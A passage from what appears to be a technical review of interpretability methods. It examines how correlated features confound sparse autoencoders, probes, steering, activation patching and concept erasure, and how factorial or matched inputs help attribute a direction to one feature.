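| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

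The correlations in the last two rows are only 0.13 and −0.11.

The omitted-variable formula explains most of this table. If the unit is active exactly when feature 1 is present, the decoder vector that minimises reconstruction error is the difference of means, which contains v₂ in proportion to the gap between the two percentages. With independent features the gap is zero, and the bias d₀ supplies the average contribution of feature 2, as Chanin and colleagues observed. In the hierarchical case the gap is 0.2. The trained unit contains slightly more v₂ than that because it is more active when both features are present, which gives those inputs more weight.

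A second example shows why training moves away from the correct vector. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone in 30% of inputs, both features occur in 10%, and the autoencoder has no biases. A unit along v₁ misses feature 2 entirely, so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the unit towards v₂ by a small angle θ adds about θ² to the error when feature 1 is alone, but removes about 2θ when both are present. A small enough tilt therefore always helps, as it did for max-margin probes. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the vector contains 30% as much of v₂ as of v₁. Swapping the two frequencies raises that ratio to 85%. The L1 penalty does not move the minimum, because feature 2 never occurs alone, so the tilted unit is active no more often than the one along v₁.

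When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second unit, it recovered both features perfectly, even with a low penalty, whether the features were positively or negatively correlated. So correlation alone does not prevent recovery if there are enough units and every combination of features occurs. When the features are hierarchical, adding a second unit leads to absorption instead of recovery.

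Hedging occurs when an autoencoder unit carries part of a feature that has no unit of its own. If the feature later gets its own unit, the old unit should lose that part. To test this in language models, researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 units to each, and trained the enlarged autoencoders further alongside copies without the new units. They then measured how far the old decoder vectors moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the movement along random vectors. This difference was much higher for autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new unit for stylesheets in web pages took the most from an old unit for the HTML attribute "rel", which is used mainly to link stylesheets.

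The trend with size is better evidence than the failure to reach zero, because random vectors are a weak baseline. Trained decoder vectors tend to point in directions where activations vary most, so almost any change in the old units will project more onto the new units than onto random vectors.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to make hedging and absorption cancel each other out. In a hierarchy, hedging adds the specific features to the general unit's encoder weights, and absorption subtracts them. With three equally common specific features, they found a weighting of the training objective that nearly eliminated both errors. When the three features had different frequencies, no single weighting worked for all of them. The method can reduce mixing, but the right weighting depends on feature frequencies that a researcher would not know in advance.

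### Too few active units

A sparse autoencoder with enough units can still mix correlated features if its L0, the average number of units active per input, is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, even though training started from the correct solution, the units for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative, and when the correlation was zero, it disappeared.

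Reconstruction error at a fixed L0, the usual measure of quality, favoured the wrong autoencoder in a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true vectors. Too high an L0 also produced units that mixed features, but this was easier to correct. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the true features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many units wrong.

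Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct vectors are not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more features than the number of units allowed to be active. When feature j is present but its own unit is inactive, adding a little of feature j to the vector of an active unit i reduces the error. The proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together, and it always predicts positive mixing, so it does not explain why the mixing vanished at zero correlation and became negative when the correlation was negative. The difference may arise because the proof leaves out the biases, which can absorb a feature's average contribution.

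Nobody knows the true L0 for language models, but the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors may indicate it. In the 50-feature model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 units trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose steeply once the L0 fell below about 200. Probes restricted to a few units also performed best at an L0 near 200. Most publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so many of them probably mix correlated features.

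The cosine measure counts any real overlap between features as a fault, as the orthogonality penalty on concept vectors does, so its agreement with probe performance is important. Its minimum was also broad in some layers, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best L0.

### What the identifiability theorems assume

Several recent theorems state when the sparse description of a set of activations is unique. They all assume that each activation is a weighted sum of a few feature vectors.

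Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask when no other set of vectors could describe the activations as economically. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two training runs must give nearly the same vectors and activities. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for extremely sparse features, and *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a condition for recovering the features' values once a network has learned a suitable projection. The table leaves out technical conditions that correlation does not affect:

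| Result | Main assumption | Features that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, unique description | Every set of K features occurs together without the others, in widely varying strengths, where K is the most that can be active | Features that always occur together, that exclude each other, or that form a hierarchy |
| Peng and colleagues, recovery with too few units | Each of two features sometimes occurs without the other | Features that always occur together or form a hierarchy (a separate theorem covers hierarchies) |
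| Nelson and colleagues, agreement between runs | Reconstruction is accurate, units active in the same or paired inputs are nearly perpendicular, strengths vary, and some pairs of inputs share only one given unit | Units that always occur together or form a hierarchy |
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | Almost no input contains more than one feature | Any features that often occur together |
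| *Complete or Sparse* | At most k features are active, and any 2k columns of the projection are linearly independent | None through correlation alone |

Most of these assumptions can hold when features are strongly but imperfectly correlated, because a few exceptions to the correlation are enough when data are unlimited. The Othello features do violate them, since legality and emptiness form a hierarchy and "A4 is empty" excludes "A4 is mine". The uniqueness theorem also requires features to vary in strength, which excludes the two-feature model, where each feature is either absent or present with a fixed vector. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown, but it identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data, so two features that always occurred together would presumably count as one.

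Feature hedging could occur even where the theorem of Peng and colleagues about too few units holds. Under that theorem, an undersized autoencoder with suitable sparsity approximately recovers the most common features, and a feature counts as recovered when some unit's vector has a high enough cosine with it. A unit that contains a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 still has a cosine of 0.97 with feature 1, so feature 1 could count as recovered even though the unit is hedged. That amount of mixing may not matter for naming a unit, but it does matter for measuring the angle between two features.

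Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two text-embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the features found with 4,096 units had matches at every larger size. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components in most cases shared none. In three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, the two largest sizes recovered both general and specific features best. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones, which is evidence that larger autoencoders do more than split features into finer ones.

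Finding the same unit in autoencoders trained on different kinds of text is better evidence that it represents a separate feature than finding it in autoencoders of different sizes. If two features are correlated in one dataset, autoencoders of every size may mix them in similar ways. The features may be correlated differently in another dataset, in which case a unit that mixes them should change.

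The theorem of Nelson and colleagues covers only agreement between runs, a definition they chose because nobody knows a real network's true features. Two runs can agree on units that differ from the underlying features. For example, units for "empty but not legal" and "legal" are never active together, so they avoid the hierarchy that violates the assumption, even though the underlying features form one. Agreement is still a useful minimum, and standard autoencoders fall well short of it. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the matched decoder vectors from two runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active units overlapped by only 40%. Allowing negative activities raised the overlap to 63%. A more flexible encoder reconstructed the activations best but had an overlap of only 38%.

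### Sentences with adjustable correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how well probes and autoencoders separate known concepts in language models. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, including science and fantasy). They could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from 0 to 1 by changing how often the two occurred together. In the 1,007 test sentences, the two were uncorrelated.

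The probes and autoencoders were trained on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each concept value was matched to the unit that correlated best with it in the training data, and that unit's correlation with the value was then measured on the test sentences. The score is the average of these correlations over values and then over concepts, so a score of 1 means that every value has a unit that tracks it perfectly. Probes scored highest up to a training correlation of 0.9, but their scores began to fall above about 0.5. Autoencoders trained on the differences between paired activations scored lower than probes, but their scores stayed level up to a training correlation of 1.

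Mueller and colleagues say that the theory of these autoencoders predicts this stability. The theory, from *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), concerns pairs of inputs in which only some of the concepts change. Such pairs can separate correlated features. If sentiment changes while the domain stays fixed, the difference between the activations contains the sentiment vector and nothing from the domain, however strongly the two correlate in ordinary text.

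Mueller and colleagues paired each sentence with another drawn at random. When the draws are independent, the changes in two labels have the same correlation as the labels. If the labels for science and positive sentiment have a correlation of 1, every pair that differs in one label also differs in the other, so the pairs add no information that could separate the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions.

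Something else must therefore explain why the score stayed level at a correlation of 1. The sentences only approximated the requested correlation, so a few may still have contained one concept without the other. These autoencoders also used the last layer, while the others used a middle layer. The score is also not very sensitive to mixing the two concepts. "Science" and "positive" together make up only about 15% of it, and a unit that responded equally to both would still have a correlation of about 0.7 with each on the test sentences. The result is good evidence that random differences do not make matters worse, but weak evidence that they separate the two concepts.

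The decline in the probes' scores is easier to explain. Mueller and colleagues fitted each probe to one label at a time, so its predictions can rely on a correlated concept.

Each concept was spread over many units, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to approach its best performance. But most units helped to predict only one concept, so Mueller and colleagues expected that steering with a unit would mainly change that concept.

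To test this, they set the best unit for each value to five times its highest activity in training and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. They define selectivity as the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The averages were:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
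|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the unintended changes add up to more than three times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each averages roughly 40% of the intended change. Some units did much better than average, but steering usually changed several concepts, even when the unit had appeared specific to one. Choosing units by their estimated effect on the output, instead of their correlation with the label, produced larger changes and slightly lower selectivity.

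Correlation in the training sentences can't be the main cause of the unintended changes, because selectivity was low even at a correlation of 0.1 and was not consistently lower at 0.9. The changes may come from the units' vectors, the network's later computation or the unusually strong intervention.

Interactions between units do not explain the changes either. When Mueller and colleagues steered with two units at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. For the autoencoders trained on differences, this is true by construction, since steering with them adds vectors to the same layer that the linear probes read. For the others, it is an empirical finding about the network, and it means that two units can change the same concept without interacting.

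## Can interventions on activations settle which feature a model uses?

Probes and sparse autoencoders use unedited activations, so any correlation between features in the inputs is also in their data. An intervention can break the correlation. Even if "A4 is empty" and "A4 is legal" almost always go together, a researcher could edit the activation to change one but not the other, and see whether the predicted moves change. However, it is hard to make an edit that changes only one of them.

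### The case for editing activations

Patients who choose a treatment often differ from those who refuse it, so medical researchers assign treatments at random, which keeps the assignment from depending on a patient's age or diet. A researcher studying a network has even better control, because they can run it twice on the same input, once with an edit to its activations and once without. Everything before the edit is identical in the two runs, so the edit must have caused any difference in the output.

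Intervening on activations shows what effect the edit has. To attribute that effect to a particular feature, we must also assume that the edit changes the output only through that feature. Economists have studied this assumption in their work on instrumental variables. In the earlier market example, rainfall was an instrumental variable because it shifted the price and did not affect what buyers wanted in any other way.

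An edit can serve as an instrument for a feature in the same way. It must change the feature, which a researcher can check by applying a probe at later layers. It must also affect the output only through that feature, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. A researcher can partly check this condition by probing for other features after the edit, but only for features that someone has labeled, and those probes may also mix features.

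Correlation threatens the exclusion restriction because researchers usually estimate the edit from data in which the features are correlated, so the edit may change more than one of them. Similarly, a randomised trial of a pill with two active ingredients can show that the pill works without showing which ingredient is responsible.

### Steering along a mixed direction

In the two-feature model, the difference of means for b is v_b + ρ·v_l. Suppose a later part of the network computes a weighted sum r·h of the activation, and write β_b = r·v_b and β_l = r·v_l for the effects of the two features on that sum. Adding the difference of means changes the sum by

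β_b + ρ·β_l

When ρ = 0.9, steering with the vector for b changes the sum by 0.9 whether the network uses only l, with β_l = 1, or only b, with β_b = 0.9. A successful edit therefore does not show which feature the network uses.

The intervention adds no information in this case, because the researcher could have calculated the same number from ordinary runs. The average of the sum when b is present, minus its average when b is absent, is also β_b + ρ·β_l, with the same omitted-variable bias. Researchers can learn more from steering when the later computation is nonlinear, as they did from the Othello board edits, where later layers combined the edited square with others.

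A second intervention can separate the two effects if the researcher knows v_l. Steering along v_l alone changes the sum by β_l, and subtracting ρ times this from the first result leaves β_b. Suppose the network uses only b, with β_b = 1, and the researcher uses the difference of means for l, v_l + ρ·v_b, in place of v_l. The first edit changes the sum by 1 and the second by 0.9. The researcher would then credit l with 0.9 and b with 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, when the true values are 0 and 1.

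A researcher who knows that both vectors are mixed, and knows ρ, can correct for the mixing. If E_b and E_l are the effects of steering with the two differences of means, then

β_b = (E_b − ρ·E_l)/(1 − ρ²)

The same formula recovered v_b from the two differences of means, and it loses precision here in the same way. If each effect has an independent standard error of 0.01, the standard error of β_b is 0.07 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.99.

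If two features always occur together, editing activations cannot settle which one the network uses. Suppose the data show only that v_b + v_l = (1, 1), and the researcher learns by steering along each coordinate that r = (1, 0), so the output depends only on the first coordinate. The network uses b if v_b = (1, 0) and v_l = (0, 1), but it uses l if the vectors are swapped. Both accounts fit every observation and every edit. Edits show how the output depends on each direction, but which feature a direction represents depends on how inputs produce activations. To learn that, the researcher needs inputs in which one feature occurs without the other.

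### Patching and the dormant pathway

Activation patching copies part of an activation from a source run into another run. The researcher doesn't have to choose how far to steer, because the source run supplies a realistic value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats most forms of patching, including replacing single neurons, as substituting a subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is one direction, given by a unit vector d. The researcher replaces the activation's projection onto d with the projection from the source run and leaves the rest unchanged.

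Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that the patch changes the output by approximately

(d·Δ)(w·d)

The patch uses d twice, first to measure the difference between the runs and then to write that difference into the activation. These two steps can depend on unrelated components of d. Suppose Δ = (1, 0), so the feature changes only the first coordinate, and w = (0, 1), so the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole activation doesn't change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1/2, because the patch measures a difference in the first coordinate and writes part of it to the second.

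Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* An illusory direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which can affect the output but barely varies on normal inputs.

They illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output. The network has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is perfectly collinear with the third, but the output ignores it. Now patch from an input x′ along the sum of the first two neurons' directions. The activation becomes

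((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. This is the same result as patching the third neuron, which actually carries the signal.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives away a bottle of milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The model usually answers "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to attention heads that record whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found little contribution from the feed-forward layer (MLP) in block 8. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions carrying this position feature with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces a desired output. The percentages in the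 middle column show how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so a value above 100% means that the average preference reversed:

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
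| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that the relevant attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation do not affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned MLP direction lying in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. They even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which makes it doubtful that the method was finding something the MLP had learned. The residual-stream direction passed the same kind of test and had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the relevant attention heads were most sensitive.

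### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction may well include some of that variation. They apply the test to the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Keeping only the part of its direction that affects the output reduces the patch's effect to 20%, so the test would wrongly reject this neuron.

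This counterexample works only if the remaining part is left shorter than unit length. Patching along a subspace uses a unit vector, and rescaling the remaining part to unit length restores the full effect. But rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output and both remaining parts lie along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The copying network therefore illustrates how the illusion arises but is a poor test of the method for detecting it. The test is more meaningful in GPT-2's MLP, where up to 768 directions affect the output.

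Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 effect too small to count as a finding, since the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers. They point out that a patch can halve a very small preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. The two groups agree on where the position feature is. The patches from Wu and colleagues' own search changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

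The objection is stronger for a second experiment, which tested factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. But they fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may only insert the other answer and would probably not generalise to other facts.

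Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the patch. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position feature and cancel each other out, and the patch would then reveal a real structure by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their argument predicts a similar direction in every MLP between two components that communicate the feature, and most MLPs seem to play little part in any given task. This reasoning and the result with random weights favour their interpretation of the GPT-2 case, but they do not show that every direction with a disconnected part is misleading.

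*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to keep patching from creating unnatural combinations of activations by choosing subspaces whose activations are nearly independent. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it suits correlated features poorly. If emptiness and legality are strongly dependent in the data, their activations will be too, and the method may put both features in the same subspace.

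### Learned directions and hidden pathways

Patching along a learned direction can overstate a feature's effect even when the feature does affect the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the other parts must be in the opposite direction. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207.

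An objective that rewards larger effects will select the first of these directions. On film reviews in one small Qwen model, a direction trained with standard DAS changed the final score three times as much as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole effect, most of the excess disappeared, both in the final activation and earlier in the network. By this standard, even the faithful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 may include some excess, since it scored 140.7% while the whole residual stream scored 123.6%.

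It is harder to say how often real interventions work through pathways that a network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made this measurable by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so the models' normal answers did not change. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", DAS used the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes, except when the pathways kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones did not help on this task, because edits that worked through planted pathways were usually closer to natural activations than edits that worked through the model's normal pathways.

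Liu and Chen had more success looking at later layers. They kept each later neuron within its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the main directions of variation, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on such neurons.

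The low figure is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons outside their range. When such pathways were planted, the same check caught 80–94% of the false successes, but it caught at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Correlated features are likely to produce the second kind of case. For example, no square can be both occupied and a legal move, but neither property is unusual by itself.

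### Erasing one of two correlated features

Steering and patching mostly show that a direction is sufficient to change the output. Erasure asks whether the network needs the information. The removal experiments by Elazar and colleagues, mentioned earlier, are an example, and their method is called amnesic probing. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the removal in one step. Let u be the difference of means for the feature, w = Σ⁻¹u the least-squares filter up to scale, and μ the average activation. The erased activation is

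h − u·[w·(h − μ)]/(w·u)

LEACE thus measures the feature with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess, and no other linear eraser achieves this with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

The change still damages correlated features. In the earlier two-feature example, with perpendicular vectors of length one and no noise, erasing b replaces l with l − ρb. If the labels are coded as 1 and −1 and the network's output was just l, then at ρ = 0.9 the size of the output falls from 1 to 0.1 in the 95% of cases where the labels agree, and its variance falls by 81%. A little noise would then change many answers, although the network never used b.

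In general, erasing b changes a linear output in proportion to β_b + ρ·β_l, the same quantity that steering with the difference of means measures, so a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If erasing b has no effect, the network probably uses neither feature, unless their effects cancel or later components compensate.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed a method to protect a second feature, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It chooses a projection that sends the difference of means for b to zero and leaves the one for l unchanged. The covariance between the activation and l therefore stays exactly the same. In the two-feature model, what remains is

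[(l − ρb)/(1 − ρ²)]·(v_l + ρ·v_b)

The projection multiplies the remaining signal by the variance inflation factor, but the signal is still proportional to l − ρb. At ρ = 0.9, a network that uses only l would produce an output of magnitude about 0.5 when the labels agree and 10 when they differ. The 0.5 is an improvement on the 0.1 it would produce without the scaling, but 10 is far outside the normal range.

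No eraser can fully avoid this trade-off. Anything uncorrelated with b can have a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with l, because the rest of l is predictable from b. For attribution, it is often better to forgo complete erasure and subtract only b·v_b, with v_b estimated from a regression on both labels. A probe could still predict b from l with 95% accuracy, but the change in the output would depend on β_b alone. The uncertainty in v_b, which depends on the regression data, would carry over to this result.

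### Are steering vectors unidentifiable in general?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that steering vectors are unidentifiable even without correlated features. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If the null space of J contains a nonzero vector v₀, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect under this approximation. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

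The algebra is correct, but it applies only if such a v₀ exists. J has one row for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. With about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, J can have full column rank, so that its null space contains only zero. The map from GPT-2's 3,072 MLP neurons to their 768 outputs must have nonzero vectors in its null space, but here the output has more dimensions than the activation, so there is no such guarantee.

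Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that J could have full rank but argue that its effective rank is lower, because many directions probably have very small effects. Vectors that differ only along those directions would be interchangeable in practice, but this is weaker than exact equivalence, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure how many such directions there are. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to lie in its null space for every prompt. Makelov and colleagues looked for a subspace of GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore, and found none. The one trivial exception is that adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect, because GPT-2's normalisation step subtracts their average. The Qwen and Llama models in the steering paper use a normalisation without that subtraction.

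The definition of equivalence is also narrow because it is based only on the model's outputs, although researchers in this setting can observe activations. They can distinguish two vectors with the same effect on the output by checking which one the activation moves along when the feature changes. As we saw earlier, the difference of means is unique even when many filters give identical predictions.

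The experiments do not test for a null space either. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted vectors for formality, politeness and humour, then added random vectors perpendicular to them. A random vector is very unlikely to lie in the null space unless the null space spans nearly the whole layer. Steering with a null-space vector alone would have no effect, but the random vectors alone achieved 95.6–101.5% of the extracted vectors' score.

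This is probably because the scores were near their maximum. A scoring rule rated each text from 0 to 1 by counting markers such as formal and informal words, and the reported differences imply formality scores of around 0.9. Suppose ordinary text from the model scores 0.88 and text steered towards formality scores 0.90. A random vector with no effect would then score 98% as high as the extracted vector. The comparison would be informative only if the extracted vector scored clearly higher than unsteered text.

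A second test compared output scores directly. It divided the distance between the outputs for v and v + v⊥, where v⊥ is perpendicular to v and equally long, by the distance between the outputs for v and a random vector of the same length. A v⊥ in the null space would give a ratio of zero, but the ratios ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. Venkatesh and Kurapath take ratios below 1 as support for equivalence, but we would also expect a ratio below 1 if J had no null space and scaled all directions equally. The first distance would then be proportional to the length of v⊥, and the second to the distance between v and the random vector, which is about √2 times as long because the two are nearly perpendicular. The expected ratio is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the six reported ratios average 0.70.

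When the researchers varied the kind of prompt, the gap between v and v + v⊥ grew. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations over 24 conditions, always above their own threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The paper does support the more modest conclusion that a coarse score can fail to distinguish very different steering vectors. However, a full-rank Jacobian would not solve the problem of correlated features, because even knowing the Jacobian J exactly would not show how to divide the sum v_b + v_l into its parts.

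### Different explanations that pass the same tests

An intervention can also fail to show which algorithm a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing the network's internal state there with its value from another input and checking that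 the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because it left less unused capacity.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement, since many circuits differ by only a neuron or a connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations would predict different results. Language models receive far more varied inputs. Still, two incompatible algorithms both passed the test perfectly, which is enough to show that passing does not identify the algorithm. A larger network might have fewer surviving explanations for a complex task, but this needs separate evidence.

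Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation isn't always necessary, because several may serve equally well if the goal is to predict or control the output. They apply this to the dispute over subspace patching, where Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly by arguing that it gives useful control. That defence succeeds for claims about control, but it doesn't answer Makelov and colleagues' question about which mechanism the network normally uses.

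*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* develops this into a general rule that evidence should be at the same level as the claim it supports, using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Probes show associations, while steering and patching show the average effects of interventions. A claim that a particular response would have been different without some internal state is counterfactual, and it also requires a model of what would have stayed the same. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This figure depends on how the survey classified ordinary verbs. For example, it treated "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, though many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read the feature.

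Matching the level is necessary but not sufficient, as the paper notes. Steering along v_b + ρ·v_l is an intervention, and "the network uses b" is a claim about an intervention, but the experiment cannot distinguish b from l, which the paper calls an identification gap. For steering, it recommends checking whether the vector works on new kinds of input, affects only the intended concept and combines predictably with other interventions. The first check is especially useful for correlated features if the new inputs change how often the features occur together. A vector re-estimated on such inputs should stay the same if it represents b alone, and turn towards or away from v_l if it is a mixture.

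## Which data and diagnostics make an attribution trustworthy?

If two features always occur together in the data, an auditor can tell which one a direction represents only by testing new inputs that contain one without the other. The auditor should therefore first check which combinations of features the data contain and whether anyone can supply the missing ones.

### Designing the inputs

A factorial design includes every combination of two or more features, ideally in equal numbers. Two yes-or-no features give four groups. If the groups are the same size, the features are uncorrelated, the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 1, and the difference of means for one feature doesn't include the effect of the other. Four groups also make it possible to test whether the effect of one feature depends on the other, which was impossible with the three groups in the earlier example of lesions and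 rulers.

*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) applies this design to three small language models. Each set of four prompts shares its surrounding context and varies only two factors, such as the attributes of two entities. Code each factor as 1 or −1, and write h₊₋ for the activation when the first is 1 and the second is −1. The vector for the first factor is then

(h₊₊ + h₊₋ − h₋₊ − h₋₋)/4

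and the vector for the interaction between the factors is

(h₊₊ − h₊₋ − h₋₊ + h₋₋)/4

Anything all four prompts share cancels out. A minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one feature, is a smaller version of the same design. It shows the feature's effect in one context, but not whether the effect is the same in others.

Researchers who cannot edit their inputs can match them instead, choosing cases so that a correlate has the same distribution in both groups being compared. Devbunova did this for prompt length when she compared benchmark questions (median 248 characters) with user requests (median 113). She divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew as many user requests from each bin as it had benchmark questions.

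Crossing or matching breaks only the correlations the researcher addresses. Devbunova crossed context with format, for example, but her probe could still have used differences between the sources of the prompts. Rewriting inputs can also introduce new differences. The language model that turned user requests into benchmark questions sometimes filled in answers. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

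### What a few exceptions add

A full factorial design isn't always necessary, because a few cases that break the correlation can add a lot of information. We saw earlier that n cases with correlation ρ are worth about n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. If each feature is present half the time and the two disagree in a share p of cases, then ρ = 1 − 2p and

n(1 − ρ²) = 4p(1 − p)n

When two features rarely disagree, the equivalent number of uncorrelated cases is about four times the number of disagreeing cases, however many agreeing cases there are. With ρ = 0.99, 1,000 cases include five disagreements and are equivalent to 20 uncorrelated cases. Adding 45 disagreements, split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, raises that number to 190. Reaching 190 with more data at the original correlation would take about 9,500 cases in total.

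In the earlier example of 1,000 late Othello positions, only ten had A4 empty but not a legal move, and the VIF was 9.1. Adding 40 more such positions would lower the VIF to 2.6.

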